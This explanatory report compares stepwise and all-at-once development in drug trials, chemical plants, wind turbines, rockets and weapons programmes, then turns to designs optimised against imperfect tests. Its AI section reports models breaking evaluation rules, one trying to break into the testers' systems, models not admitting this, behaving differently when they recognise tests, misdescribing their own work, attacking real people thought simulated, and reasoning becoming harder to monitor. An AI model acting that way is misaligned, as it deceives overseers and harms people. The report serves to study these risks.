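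Phase 2 patients may also differ from the people who will eventually take the drug. Researchers often choose patients with few other illnesses, or those they think most likely to respond. Suppose such patients make up half of all patients, and 40 percent of them respond, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A phase 3 trial that admitted everyone would find a response rate of 25 percent, even if the phase 2 result was accurate for the patients it tested.

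### The rule of three

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the n patients in a trial is harmed, the trial rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates of harm above about 3/n.

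| Patients on the drug | Highest rate still plausible after no cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 27 | 8% | 1% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients on the drug can therefore only just rule out a harm that affects one in 1,000, and a harm that affects one in 10,000 would probably not appear in it. If 10 million people later took the drug, that rarer harm would affect about 1,000 of them.

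In practice, trials are somewhat worse at detecting side effects than the table implies. Some patients are in the placebo group and don't count towards n. Researchers may also learn little from a single case if the same illness occurs in people who don't take the drug. One liver failure among 3,000 patients could be a coincidence, and researchers would need to see several more to be confident that the drug was responsible.

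Companies could run larger trials to rule out rarer harms, but ruling out a harm one-tenth as common takes ten times as many patients. Regulators instead approve the drug and rely on phase 4 to find the remaining harms. Phase 4 is closer to a gradual rollout than to a pilot plant, because the product is finished and its faults show up in ordinary patients.

### Merging phases

Running the phases separately is slow because the company has to analyse one trial, plan the next, get approval and recruit new patients. A merged phase 2/3 trial continues with the same patients if the early results are good enough, and stops if they aren't.

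The HEALEY ALS Platform Trial, which supplied the cost per patient, began in 2019 and tests several drugs within one organisation. A new drug can join without the cost of setting up another trial. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a merged phase 2/3 trial of this type takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Building the shared platform cost only about $2.3 million in 2025 dollars. The paper adds that any combined phase 2/3 trial can save time in this way, even without a shared platform.

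When phases are merged, researchers write the rule for continuing in advance. This protects the decision from pressure to continue, but it gives them less freedom to use what they have learned. After a separate phase 2 trial, a company can change the dose or choose different patients, much as engineers repair a design after a pilot run. Checking the data more often also raises the risk of wrongly finding an effect. If researchers test a useless drug halfway through and again at the end, each time with the usual 5 percent risk of error, the total risk rises to about 8 percent, so they have to set stricter thresholds to bring it back down.

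Merged trials can also be small. In a trial of 160 patients, only some of whom receive the drug, a harm affecting one person in 50 could be missed. That risk may be acceptable for a disease as deadly as ALS but would be hard to justify for a mild one.

### Drugs designed with AI

AI-designed drugs go through the same trial phases, and none had won full FDA approval by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that they passed phase 1 about 80 to 90 percent of the time but phase 2 only about 40 percent, roughly the historical average. It suggests that AI methods are good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what phase 1 tests. Success in phase 2 depends on whether the chosen target in the body drives the disease, and AI systems haven't yet been shown to choose targets better than people do.

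The phase 1 advantage is uncertain because the sample is small and not random. Its size also depends on the baseline. A pass rate of 80 to 90 percent is far above the historical range of 40 to 65 percent, but closer to the FDA's 70 percent. The review of cancer drug discovery also cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programmes have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

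A higher pass rate in phase 1, even if real, would save little money unless the later phases improved too. Suppose 40 percent of drugs pass phase 2 and 50 percent pass phase 3. Each drug that passes phase 3 then requires an average of five phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials, regardless of the phase 1 pass rate. Raising that rate from 50 to 85 percent only cuts the number of phase 1 trials from ten to about six, and phase 1 trials are the cheapest.

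Individual drugs have had mixed results. A drug for ALS from Verge Genomics failed to get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. Dermatology Times reported that in two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. In another trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for an existing drug of the same type. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

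However, zasocitinib is weak evidence about AI. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis also suits small trials unusually well, because the result patients want is visible within weeks.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test because AI systems chose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. The next trial divided 71 patients equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, so each group had only about 18. *The Shared Pathological Niche in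 Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 on the placebo.

A difference of 119 millilitres is promising, but with 18 patients per group, a few unusual results could account for much of it. The phase 3 trial, which treated its first patient in September 2026, will follow about 320 patients for a year. It has 4.5 times as many patients as the previous trial and lasts a little over four times as long, so it is a modest step up in both size and length. The main results are due in October 2029, about three years after that first treatment. By comparison, Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a molecule ready for further testing.

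## Do projects that take smaller steps turn out better?

The accident at T2 Laboratories and the shutdown of the B Reactor each show how one project went wrong. Finding out whether small steps usually help requires comparing many projects. Merrow and colleagues did this for chemical plants in the 1981 RAND study that supplied the plant costs at the start of this report.

### New technology in 44 chemical plants

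Thirty-four firms, mostly in oil, chemicals and minerals, gave RAND more than 400 pieces of information on each plant, including its monthly output and the major cost estimates. The firms largely chose which plants to include. RAND wanted plants with some new technology, so the sample was more innovative than the industry as a whole. RAND also asked firms not to choose a plant only because it had missed its budget or output target.

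The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Estimates made during research averaged 49 percent of the final cost, and even those made when the engineering was nearly finished averaged 93 percent. Outside causes such as inflation, new regulations and bad luck, which many people in the industry blamed, explained only about a quarter of the shortfall, even when combined with changes in what the owner wanted to build.

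Cost estimates were less accurate for plants that spent more of their budget on technology new to commercial use. According to the study's cost equation, an otherwise average plant estimated at $100 million will cost about $118 million if 15 percent of the estimate is for new technology, and about $139 million if 60 percent is.

Merrow and colleagues measured each plant's output as its average production in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity. Early problems should have been fixed by then. Firms usually plan on 85 to 95 percent, but the 43 plants with output data averaged 72 percent, and 22 of them fell below 85 percent. Nearly a quarter ran at half capacity or less.

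The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of capacity, while the other 34 averaged 66 percent. A gap that large can ruin a project. In the study's example, a plant making oil from shale and running at 85 percent of capacity could earn its owner a 15 percent return with oil priced at less than $40 a barrel. At 50 percent of capacity, the price would have to exceed $60 for the same return.

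A plant's size, in contrast, had no detectable relationship with its performance, whether the researchers measured size by capacity or cost. The total number of steps didn't matter either, once they allowed for the number of new steps.

This doesn't mean that large scale factors are safe, because a plant can be huge and still be only slightly larger than the one before it. The researchers asked firms about scale-up from earlier units, but didn't include it among the eight measures of innovation that they compared with output. The count of new steps probably reflects some of the scale-up, since a step that is new to commercial use has often been scaled up a great deal from a pilot plant or laboratory bench.

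### The equation applied to two plants

The researchers then used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Four factors predicted output best:

output (%) = 85.77 − 9.69 × N + 0.33 × B − 4.12 × W − 17.91 × S

N is the number of new steps. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material balances that engineers knew from earlier commercial plants. These balances are calculations of how much energy and material flow through each step, which engineers use to size the equipment. W is a rating from 0 to 5 of how difficult it was to handle waste during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids, which scale up badly, and 0 otherwise.

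Here are the results for two invented plants that handle only liquids:

| | Plant with one new step | Plant with four new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| New steps | −9.7 | −38.8 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | +26.4 (80% known) | +9.9 (30% known) |
| Waste handling, rated 2 | −8.2 | −8.2 |
| Predicted output | 94% | 49% |

Of the 45-point difference, 29 points come from the three extra new steps and the other 16 from the balances. New steps don't always make the balances less certain. Merrow and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on where in the process the new steps are. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers still know what flows through the first nine, but if the first step is new, they may have to guess what reaches all the others.

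The equation explained about 90 percent of the variation in output, with a typical error of 9 points. These figures probably overstate how well it would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the four factors from a long list by how well they fitted these 43 plants. They warned against applying the exact numbers to other plants, but thought the equation could at least be used to separate risky projects from safe ones.

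### One new step at a time, or all at once?

Firms often introduced several new steps in one plant, even when they could have introduced them one at a time, because they wanted to build the best plant that technology allowed. Merrow and colleagues thought this made sense only if the expected profit was high enough to make up for a bad result, or if the plant was a full-size experiment for later ones. The plants that ran at less than 40 percent of capacity had four or more new steps, and their engineers knew few of the balances from earlier plants.

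Under the equation, spreading new steps across several plants doesn't reduce the total loss of output. Suppose a company plans four plants and has four new steps to introduce. If it puts them all in the first plant, that plant loses about 39 points and the other three lose nothing, because the steps are no longer new. If it puts one in each plant, each loses about 10 points, and the total is again about 39. The researchers also tried equations in which losses could grow faster than the number of steps, but these fitted no better.

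Spreading new steps across several plants can help because one large loss may do more harm than several small ones. Four plants that each run 10 points low may all make money, while one that runs 39 points low may have to close. If it closes early, its owner may learn little about any of the four steps. Faults are also easier to trace when only one thing has changed, as T2's constantly changing recipe showed.

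Spreading new steps across several plants is slow, however. In the RAND sample, the stages from defining a project to the end of start-up took about five years in all, although some overlapped. A company that waited for each plant to run before designing the next could need 15 years to get from its first new step to its fourth. Some new steps also depend on each other, so they can't be introduced separately.

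### What pilots cost and how often they fail

The 1981 study also found no link between pilot plants and results. This is some evidence against stepwise verification, but missing data weakened the analysis. Firms also tend to build pilots for the processes that worry them most, so plants with pilots could perform no better than average even if the pilots helped.

Edward Merrow, who led the study, later founded the consultancy IPA. Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, draws on its database of just under 1,300 major projects with some innovation. For chemical processes, he gives figures for integrated pilot plants and for process development units, which test only the new steps:

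| | Process development unit | Integrated pilot plant |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $8 million | $15 million |
| Mean cost | $30 million | $59 million |
| Time from early planning to the end of start-up | 28 months | 29 months |
| Failed to deliver the essential data | 60% | 30% |

In these failures, the team usually knows that it didn't get the data it needed, so it doesn't mistake the result for a pass. Merrow says that only well-funded and disciplined companies then build an integrated pilot. Others try to design around the missing data.

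Building a process development unit first, and a pilot only if the unit fails, would cost more on average than going straight to the pilot. At the median costs, a company would spend $8 million on the unit and have a 60 percent chance of spending another $15 million on the pilot, for an average of $17 million instead of $15 million. The average time would rise from 29 months to 45. The chance of getting the data would rise from 70 to 82 percent if a failure of the unit didn't make a failure of the pilot more likely, but it probably does, because some processes are harder to test than others.

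Merrow describes a biofuels project that skipped the pilot to save time. The team had tested only clean laboratory feeds. Its bench reactor had fouled and sometimes overheated, so the team added a second reactor and extra catalyst and started studying the overheating. Late in the detailed engineering, the team found that it couldn't complete the heat and material balances and paused the project indefinitely. Another company designed a plastics recycling plant after tests with simulated waste. During the full-size project, it discovered that real waste plastic contains things like cigarette butts and chewing gum. Its process couldn't handle one of the contaminants, so the company had to stop and build a pilot.

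But one project in the database succeeded after going straight from the bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger. It had only two new steps and handled only liquids and gases, so the process itself wasn't very new. Merrow doesn't say how many other projects tried a jump like that and failed.

### Smaller penalties for liquids and gases

The newer data also revise the cost of each new step. Merrow reports that it depends heavily on what the plant processes:

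| Material | Output lost per new step in months 7 to 12 |
|---|---|
| Liquids and gases | 2.6% |
| Uniform solids | Nearly 8% |
| Mixed solids, such as ore or household waste | More than for uniform solids |

For a plant that handles only liquids, four new steps would therefore reduce performance by about 10 points, rather than the 39 in the 1981 equation. The two figures come from different samples and calculations, but the gap is large enough to matter. A rule of one new step at a time would be much easier to justify for plants that handle mixed solids, where those with three new steps produced less than half of what their owners had planned.

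The larger database also revealed a risk that the 1981 study had looked for and not found. About half of the 1,300 projects had no new steps and only combined proven steps in a new way. Each new combination was still associated with a 4.7 percent loss of output and an extra half month of start-up time. Project teams often don't regard this as innovation, so they don't check how well the steps will work together. For example, one step may deliver material unevenly to the next, so the plant needs a storage tank that nobody planned. Companies almost never build a pilot to test a new combination unless some of the steps are also new, so the first test is normally at full size.

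Companies hardly raise their budgets to cover these risks. Each new step adds 3.1 percent to a project's cost overrun, but companies add only 0.3 percent to the reserve for surprises. Merrow blames internal politics, because he thinks the teams understand the danger.

IPA sells advice on these problems, including a workshop on bringing new technology to market. It keeps its data private, so outsiders can't check how it counts new steps or which projects it leaves out. The size of the database is also unclear. In *Driving Success in Innovative Technology Projects*, another IPA article, Nikolopoulos mentions more than 1,500 projects with at least one new step, while only about half of Merrow's 1,300 projects had one. The difference may be because Merrow counted only major projects. The 1981 and 2024 studies also share an author and a way of thinking, so they are not independent confirmations.

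### Wind turbines in Denmark, Germany and the United States

Wind power offers a comparison from outside the chemical industry. After the oil crisis of 1973, several governments paid for very large turbines, while small Danish manufacturers sold modest ones to farmers and cooperatives and slowly built larger models. The table uses Vestas as an example of the Danish firms and leaves out some intermediate models.

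| | Power of successive turbines (kilowatts) | Largest scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Vestas, 1979–2002 | 30, 55, 90, 225, 500, 600, 1,650, 2,000, 3,000 | 2.75 |
| US MOD programme, 1975–1987 | 100, 200, 2,000, 2,500, 3,200 | 10 |
| Germany, 1957–1983 | 100, 3,000 | 30 |

Germany's Growian had a rotor 100 metres across, about three times the diameter of the country's earlier 100-kilowatt research turbine. It first turned in 1983, developed cracks in its hub and ran for only about 420 hours before its owners gave up on it in 1987. In the United States, the 2,000-kilowatt MOD-1 disturbed people living nearby with a low thumping noise and broke down within two years. None of the MOD machines became a commercial success. The Danish firms sold thousands of turbines in California in the 1980s and later led the world market.

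The American programme is the more interesting failure because it did build progressively larger machines, but it didn't wait to learn from one before designing the next. Boeing began designing the MOD-2 in 1977, two years before the MOD-1 first ran. The Manhattan Project took a similar approach with Hanford.

The programmes differed in more than step size. Growian and the MOD turbines had two blades and fairly light, flexible structures, while most Danish firms copied a sturdy three-bladed design that had worked at Gedser in the 1950s and 1960s. The Danish turbines therefore took small steps in design as well as in size. Denmark also subsidised buyers, and from 1979 it did so only for models approved by the test station at Risø, which gave manufacturers something close to a hold point. Owners shared their output and breakdown figures, and firms with hundreds of turbines in the field learned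 far more about wear than a government could from one.

Denmark also built large turbines, with mixed results. Two 630-kilowatt turbines that the government and utilities built at Nibe had trouble with their blades. But in 1978 teachers, students and volunteers at the Tvind schools finished a turbine designed for 2,000 kilowatts, and it ran for decades, although usually at half that power or less. Running a machine cautiously can offset some of the risk of a large jump in size.

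The gradual route was also slow. Vestas reached 3,000 kilowatts in 2002, 19 years after Growian. It could afford to take small steps because customers were buying its working turbines throughout that time. A designer whose early versions have no buyers has to fund each step some other way.

### The Saturn V flew complete on its first launch

The best-known case against small steps is the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Wernher von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top and add the live upper stages on later flights. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered them to fly everything live from the start, a method called all-up testing. The first launch succeeded in November 1967, and the third carried three people around the Moon in December 1968.

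All-up testing makes sense when each test destroys what it tests. A launch with dummy upper stages uses up a first stage without testing the other two. Suppose each stage has a 90 percent chance of working. A rocket with all three stages live then has an 81 percent chance of getting far enough to test its third stage on the first flight, whereas adding one live stage at a time takes at least three flights. But if the first stage fails, it destroys two good upper stages as well.

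On the second flight, in April 1968, the live upper stages revealed a fault that dummy stages would have missed. Two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart. Engineers traced the trouble to a thin fuel line that had passed every test on the ground. Those tests gave a false pass because air condensed on the cold line and damped its vibrations. In the vacuum of space, the line shook until it broke.

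The Saturn V was also a much smaller step than its first flight suggests. Engineers had fired each stage on the ground, and testing had destroyed two second stages and a third stage before any Saturn V flew. A version of the third stage had already flown on the smaller Saturn IB. The Saturn V had about five times that rocket's thrust at launch, well within the tenfold rule. The flight in November 1967 was new mainly in its combination of stages, and Merrow says companies usually have to test that kind of novelty at full size.

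The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew as a complete rocket from its first launch, but its builders never fired the 30-engine first stage as a unit on the ground. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was burning. The Soviet programme also had less money and less time, so the missing test can't fully explain the failures. Still, both rockets skipped stage-by-stage flight tests, and the Saturn V, which succeeded, had gone through more steps of testing on the ground.

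### Immature technology in weapons programmes

Weapons programmes provide the longest public record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compares programmes that started with mature technology to those that didn't. It measures maturity in technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. A technology normally counts as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions.

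Among the 52 weapons programmes in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9 percent in those that began with immature technology and 4.8 percent in those that began with mature technology. In an exploratory analysis of 17 programmes, GAO (2019) also found that costs and schedules grew less in those that had followed at least one of three practices. Two of these were to demonstrate the critical technologies in nearly final form and to finish a preliminary design review, both before starting development. Defense One (2022), citing GAO, says that finishing the review this early can cut cost growth by 36 percent and schedule growth by 31 percent. A design review is done on paper, so some of the benefit of going slowly may come from thinking before building, with or without a small test.

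The Pentagon has since created a faster route for new weapons, which programmes should complete within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Eight of the 18 are still on the fast route, and seven of those still have immature technology. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX, a fighter that started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The F-15EX is an incremental design, an updated version of an aircraft in service since the 1970s.

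A design that starts out close to a working one can also change until it no longer is. The US Navy based its Constellation frigate on a ship already in service with European navies, then changed it until little of the original remained. In November 2025, after years in which the design kept changing, the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two. Overseers who approve a design because it resembles a working one need to check before construction that it still does.

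GAO now recommends that programmes on the fast route either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. This is close to a rule for incremental design, although it covers the use of new technology and doesn't cover how much a design is scaled up at each step.

Evidence for prototypes themselves is weaker. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, calls the statistical record of military prototyping mixed. It adds that RAND found a benefit for large programmes with less mature technology, where there is the most to learn from a test. In a RAND report, *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, Drezner (1992) concluded that firm rules for when to build a prototype were neither possible nor desirable, and that experienced managers and engineers should decide.

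### Do small steps cause the better results?

In almost all of this evidence, people chose how far to leap. If they leap mainly on hard problems, leaps will fail more often even when the size of the step makes no difference. Suppose 90 percent of easy projects succeed and 50 percent of hard ones, however they proceed:

| | Small steps | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy projects | 72 of 80 succeed | 18 of 20 succeed |
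| Hard projects | 10 of 20 succeed | 40 of 80 succeed |
| All projects | 82% | 58% |

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the choice of projects, a problem statisticians call confounding. It clearly affects weapons programmes. GAO's *Best Practices* found that managers sometimes accepted immature technology because inflexible performance requirements left them little choice. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO also studied nine programmes in which modest requirements and early, detailed engineering coincided with better results. It's hard to tell how much the modest requirements, the engineering and the maturity of the technology each contributed.

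Confounding can also hide harmful effects. Merrow found no link between new technology and late projects, and attributed this to the extra staff and money that innovative projects get. Nearly half of the significantly innovative projects had permission to spend extra to save time, compared with about 30 percent of all projects.

The chemical evidence is stronger. When Merrow and colleagues predicted output from only the new steps and the balances, each new step lowered predicted output by 9.2 points. When they added solids and waste handling, which both make a plant harder to run, the figure was 9.7. If new steps were only a sign of a difficult process, it should have shrunk. Many firms had also bundled their new steps by choice, not because a hard problem forced them to. But firms that bundle may be overconfident in other ways too. In the 2024 data, the loss of output per new step more than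 doubled when the owner's project team lacked people from some of the necessary departments.

This evidence supports limiting how much is new in one full-size plant. It gives much less support to the claim that testing at small scale first makes the plant work better. The main evidence for that claim is still the reasoning about costs and the individual cases in which a small test revealed a fault, or could have.

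Another problem is that unfinished projects rarely appear in the data. According to Chemical Processing, many technologies pass their laboratory tests and never reach industrial use. Suppose 60 out of 100 designs would work. One group of companies builds all 100 and gets 60 working plants. Another group tests 100 similar designs first, drops 60 and builds 40, of which 36 work. Counting only finished plants gives success rates of 60 and 90 percent, but leaves out the 36 failed plants the second group avoided and the 24 good designs it dropped.

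Missing failures can also make large leaps look better than they are. IPA has to exclude plants that never reached steady operation from its average start-up times, because their start-up never ended, so those averages omit the worst results of adding many new steps.

Drug researchers can estimate how many candidates drop out at each phase because companies have to register most of their trials, including those that fail. Chemical companies have no such register for pilot plants, so nobody can say how many good processes they have abandoned partway through scale-up.

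## Can a design pass the small test because it was optimised to?

The records of chemical plants, wind turbines and weapons cover designs by people, who usually tested only a few candidates. An AI system could generate thousands of designs, score them all in a simulation or a cheap laboratory test, and submit only those with the highest scores. A high score is then weaker evidence that a design works, because choosing the top scorers can select bad designs that scored well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test. The design or its designer may also detect the test and behave differently during it.

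### The best of a thousand

Suppose the true quality of designs is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. A design's test score is its true quality plus a random error, which is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit.

Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41 units. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 4.6 units above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so on average the winner is about 2.3 units better than an average design, and the other 2.3 units of its score are error.

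| Designs tested | Best score, on average | True quality of that design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A larger search finds better designs, but their scores also exceed their true quality by more. If a plant needs a quality of 3 to make money, a design that scores 4.6 has only about a 16 percent chance of being good enough.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. Someone who knows how large the errors are can correct for this, here by halving every score. That gives a realistic forecast for the winner but doesn't change which design wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

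### Rare, large errors

Normal errors are almost never enormous, but a faulty simulation can be wrong by a huge amount in a few unusual cases. Suppose one design in 1,000 has an odd shape that makes the simulation leave out some of the reactor's heat, which adds 10 units to the score. A team that tests 10 designs has a 1 percent chance of including one, so it could use the simulation for years without noticing the fault.

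A search through 1,000 designs has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that benefits from the fault, and that design will almost always win. Because it wins through the fault, its true quality averages about 0.2, not much better than that of a design picked at random. Averaged over searches with and without such a design, the winner from 1,000 scores much higher than the winner from 10 but has a slightly lower true quality, about 1.0 compared with 1.1.

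*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case. Normally distributed errors in the score do only limited harm. But if the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common, and have a thicker tail than true quality does, a higher score goes with lower quality among the highest scorers.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The pilot plant examples here are invented.

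| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in a pilot plant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains errors, and the search selects for them | The highest of 1,000 measured yields is partly luck |
| Extremal | The search goes beyond the range in which score and quality rise together | Finer catalyst particles raise the yield, until they are so fine that they clog the full-size reactor |
| Causal | Changing the thing measured doesn't change the quality it normally indicates | Pale product is usually purer, so the designer adds a bleaching step |
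| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the score | Control software runs the plant differently during the test |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it in much the same way as halving the scores. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply. It is also particularly dangerous for leapfrog designs, since a hard search for the highest score tends to end far outside the validated range.

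The adversarial kind needs a capable designer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that optimise an imperfect score, says this kind was not expected in its experiments because the models weren't powerful enough. It warns that future models might be powerful enough, and that its results might then no longer hold.

### Exploiting a flaw in the test

A designer can exploit a flaw in a test without knowing that the flaw exists. Suppose an AI system must choose between two catalysts. One gives a steady yield of 90 percent. The other starts at 97 percent and loses one percentage point every 100 hours. In a 200-hour pilot run the second averages 96 percent, so the system chooses it. Over 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, it averages only 77 percent. The second catalyst has the higher average yield in any run shorter than 1,400 hours, or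 about eight weeks. With thousands of catalysts to choose from, the system is likely to find one that performs very well for 200 hours, whether or not it lasts.

AI models also exploit flaws more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models hacking tasks inside a simulated computer network, with rules about what they may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to break those rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it tried to break into AISI's own testing systems.

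More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming that a model meant to deceive anyone. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but that makes no difference to someone relying on the score.

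### Volkswagen's test mode

The best-known case of a design detecting its test is Volkswagen's, which from about 2009 sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

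In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens among them emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. US regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

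The car wrongly passed the laboratory test because Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what the conditions would be. The test was physical and used a full-size car, so neither a written review nor a large scale factor can explain the false pass. A regulator who repeated the test in another laboratory would have got the same result. The European Union began requiring on-road tests for new car models in 2017.

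### AI systems that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed the car to detect the test, but an AI designer might recognise a test without being programmed to. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during a test and behave differently in use. It also expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

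AI models are recognising tests more often, although researchers measure this in different ways, so their percentages aren't comparable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near the level of American ones within a few months. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave one Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, a recognition score of 60 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). In AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网科技, 2026, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*).

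A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on the thought. Anthropic found signals inside the model linking its awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

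Two experiments measured behaviour directly and found different effects. In one, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task. When a line at the start of the task identified it as a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

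*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what a model trying to look good would do. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the other direction. These results are not very reassuring for pilot plants, because an AI designer will normally know that the pilot measures things like yield and purity.

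Models can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An AI designer that mistook a real plant for a test could be similarly careless about safety.

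Researchers often detect this kind of thinking by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

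None of these experiments involved a physical design. They show that an AI designer may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it, but they fall far short of showing that it would design a plant to give misleading results in a pilot test.

### Why a pilot plant is harder to fool than a reviewer

A reviewer sees only a description of the design, which can be persuasive, incomplete or wrong. In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, yet it looked honest on a casual reading of the runs. In a pilot plant, a clogged reactor raises the pressure even if the design document is well written.

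Operators can also check a pilot's results against the conservation of mass. If 100 kilograms of feed enter over a day and only 90 kilograms of product and waste leave, the other 10 kilograms must be building up in the plant, leaking out or missing from the measurements. A faulty simulation can lose material without anyone noticing.

Pilots are also too expensive to run by the thousand, so most of the search has to take place in simulation. The pilot can then correct the simulation's errors. The winner of 1,000 simulated designs, which scored 4.6 in simulation, would score about 2.3 in the pilot on average, which is its true quality.

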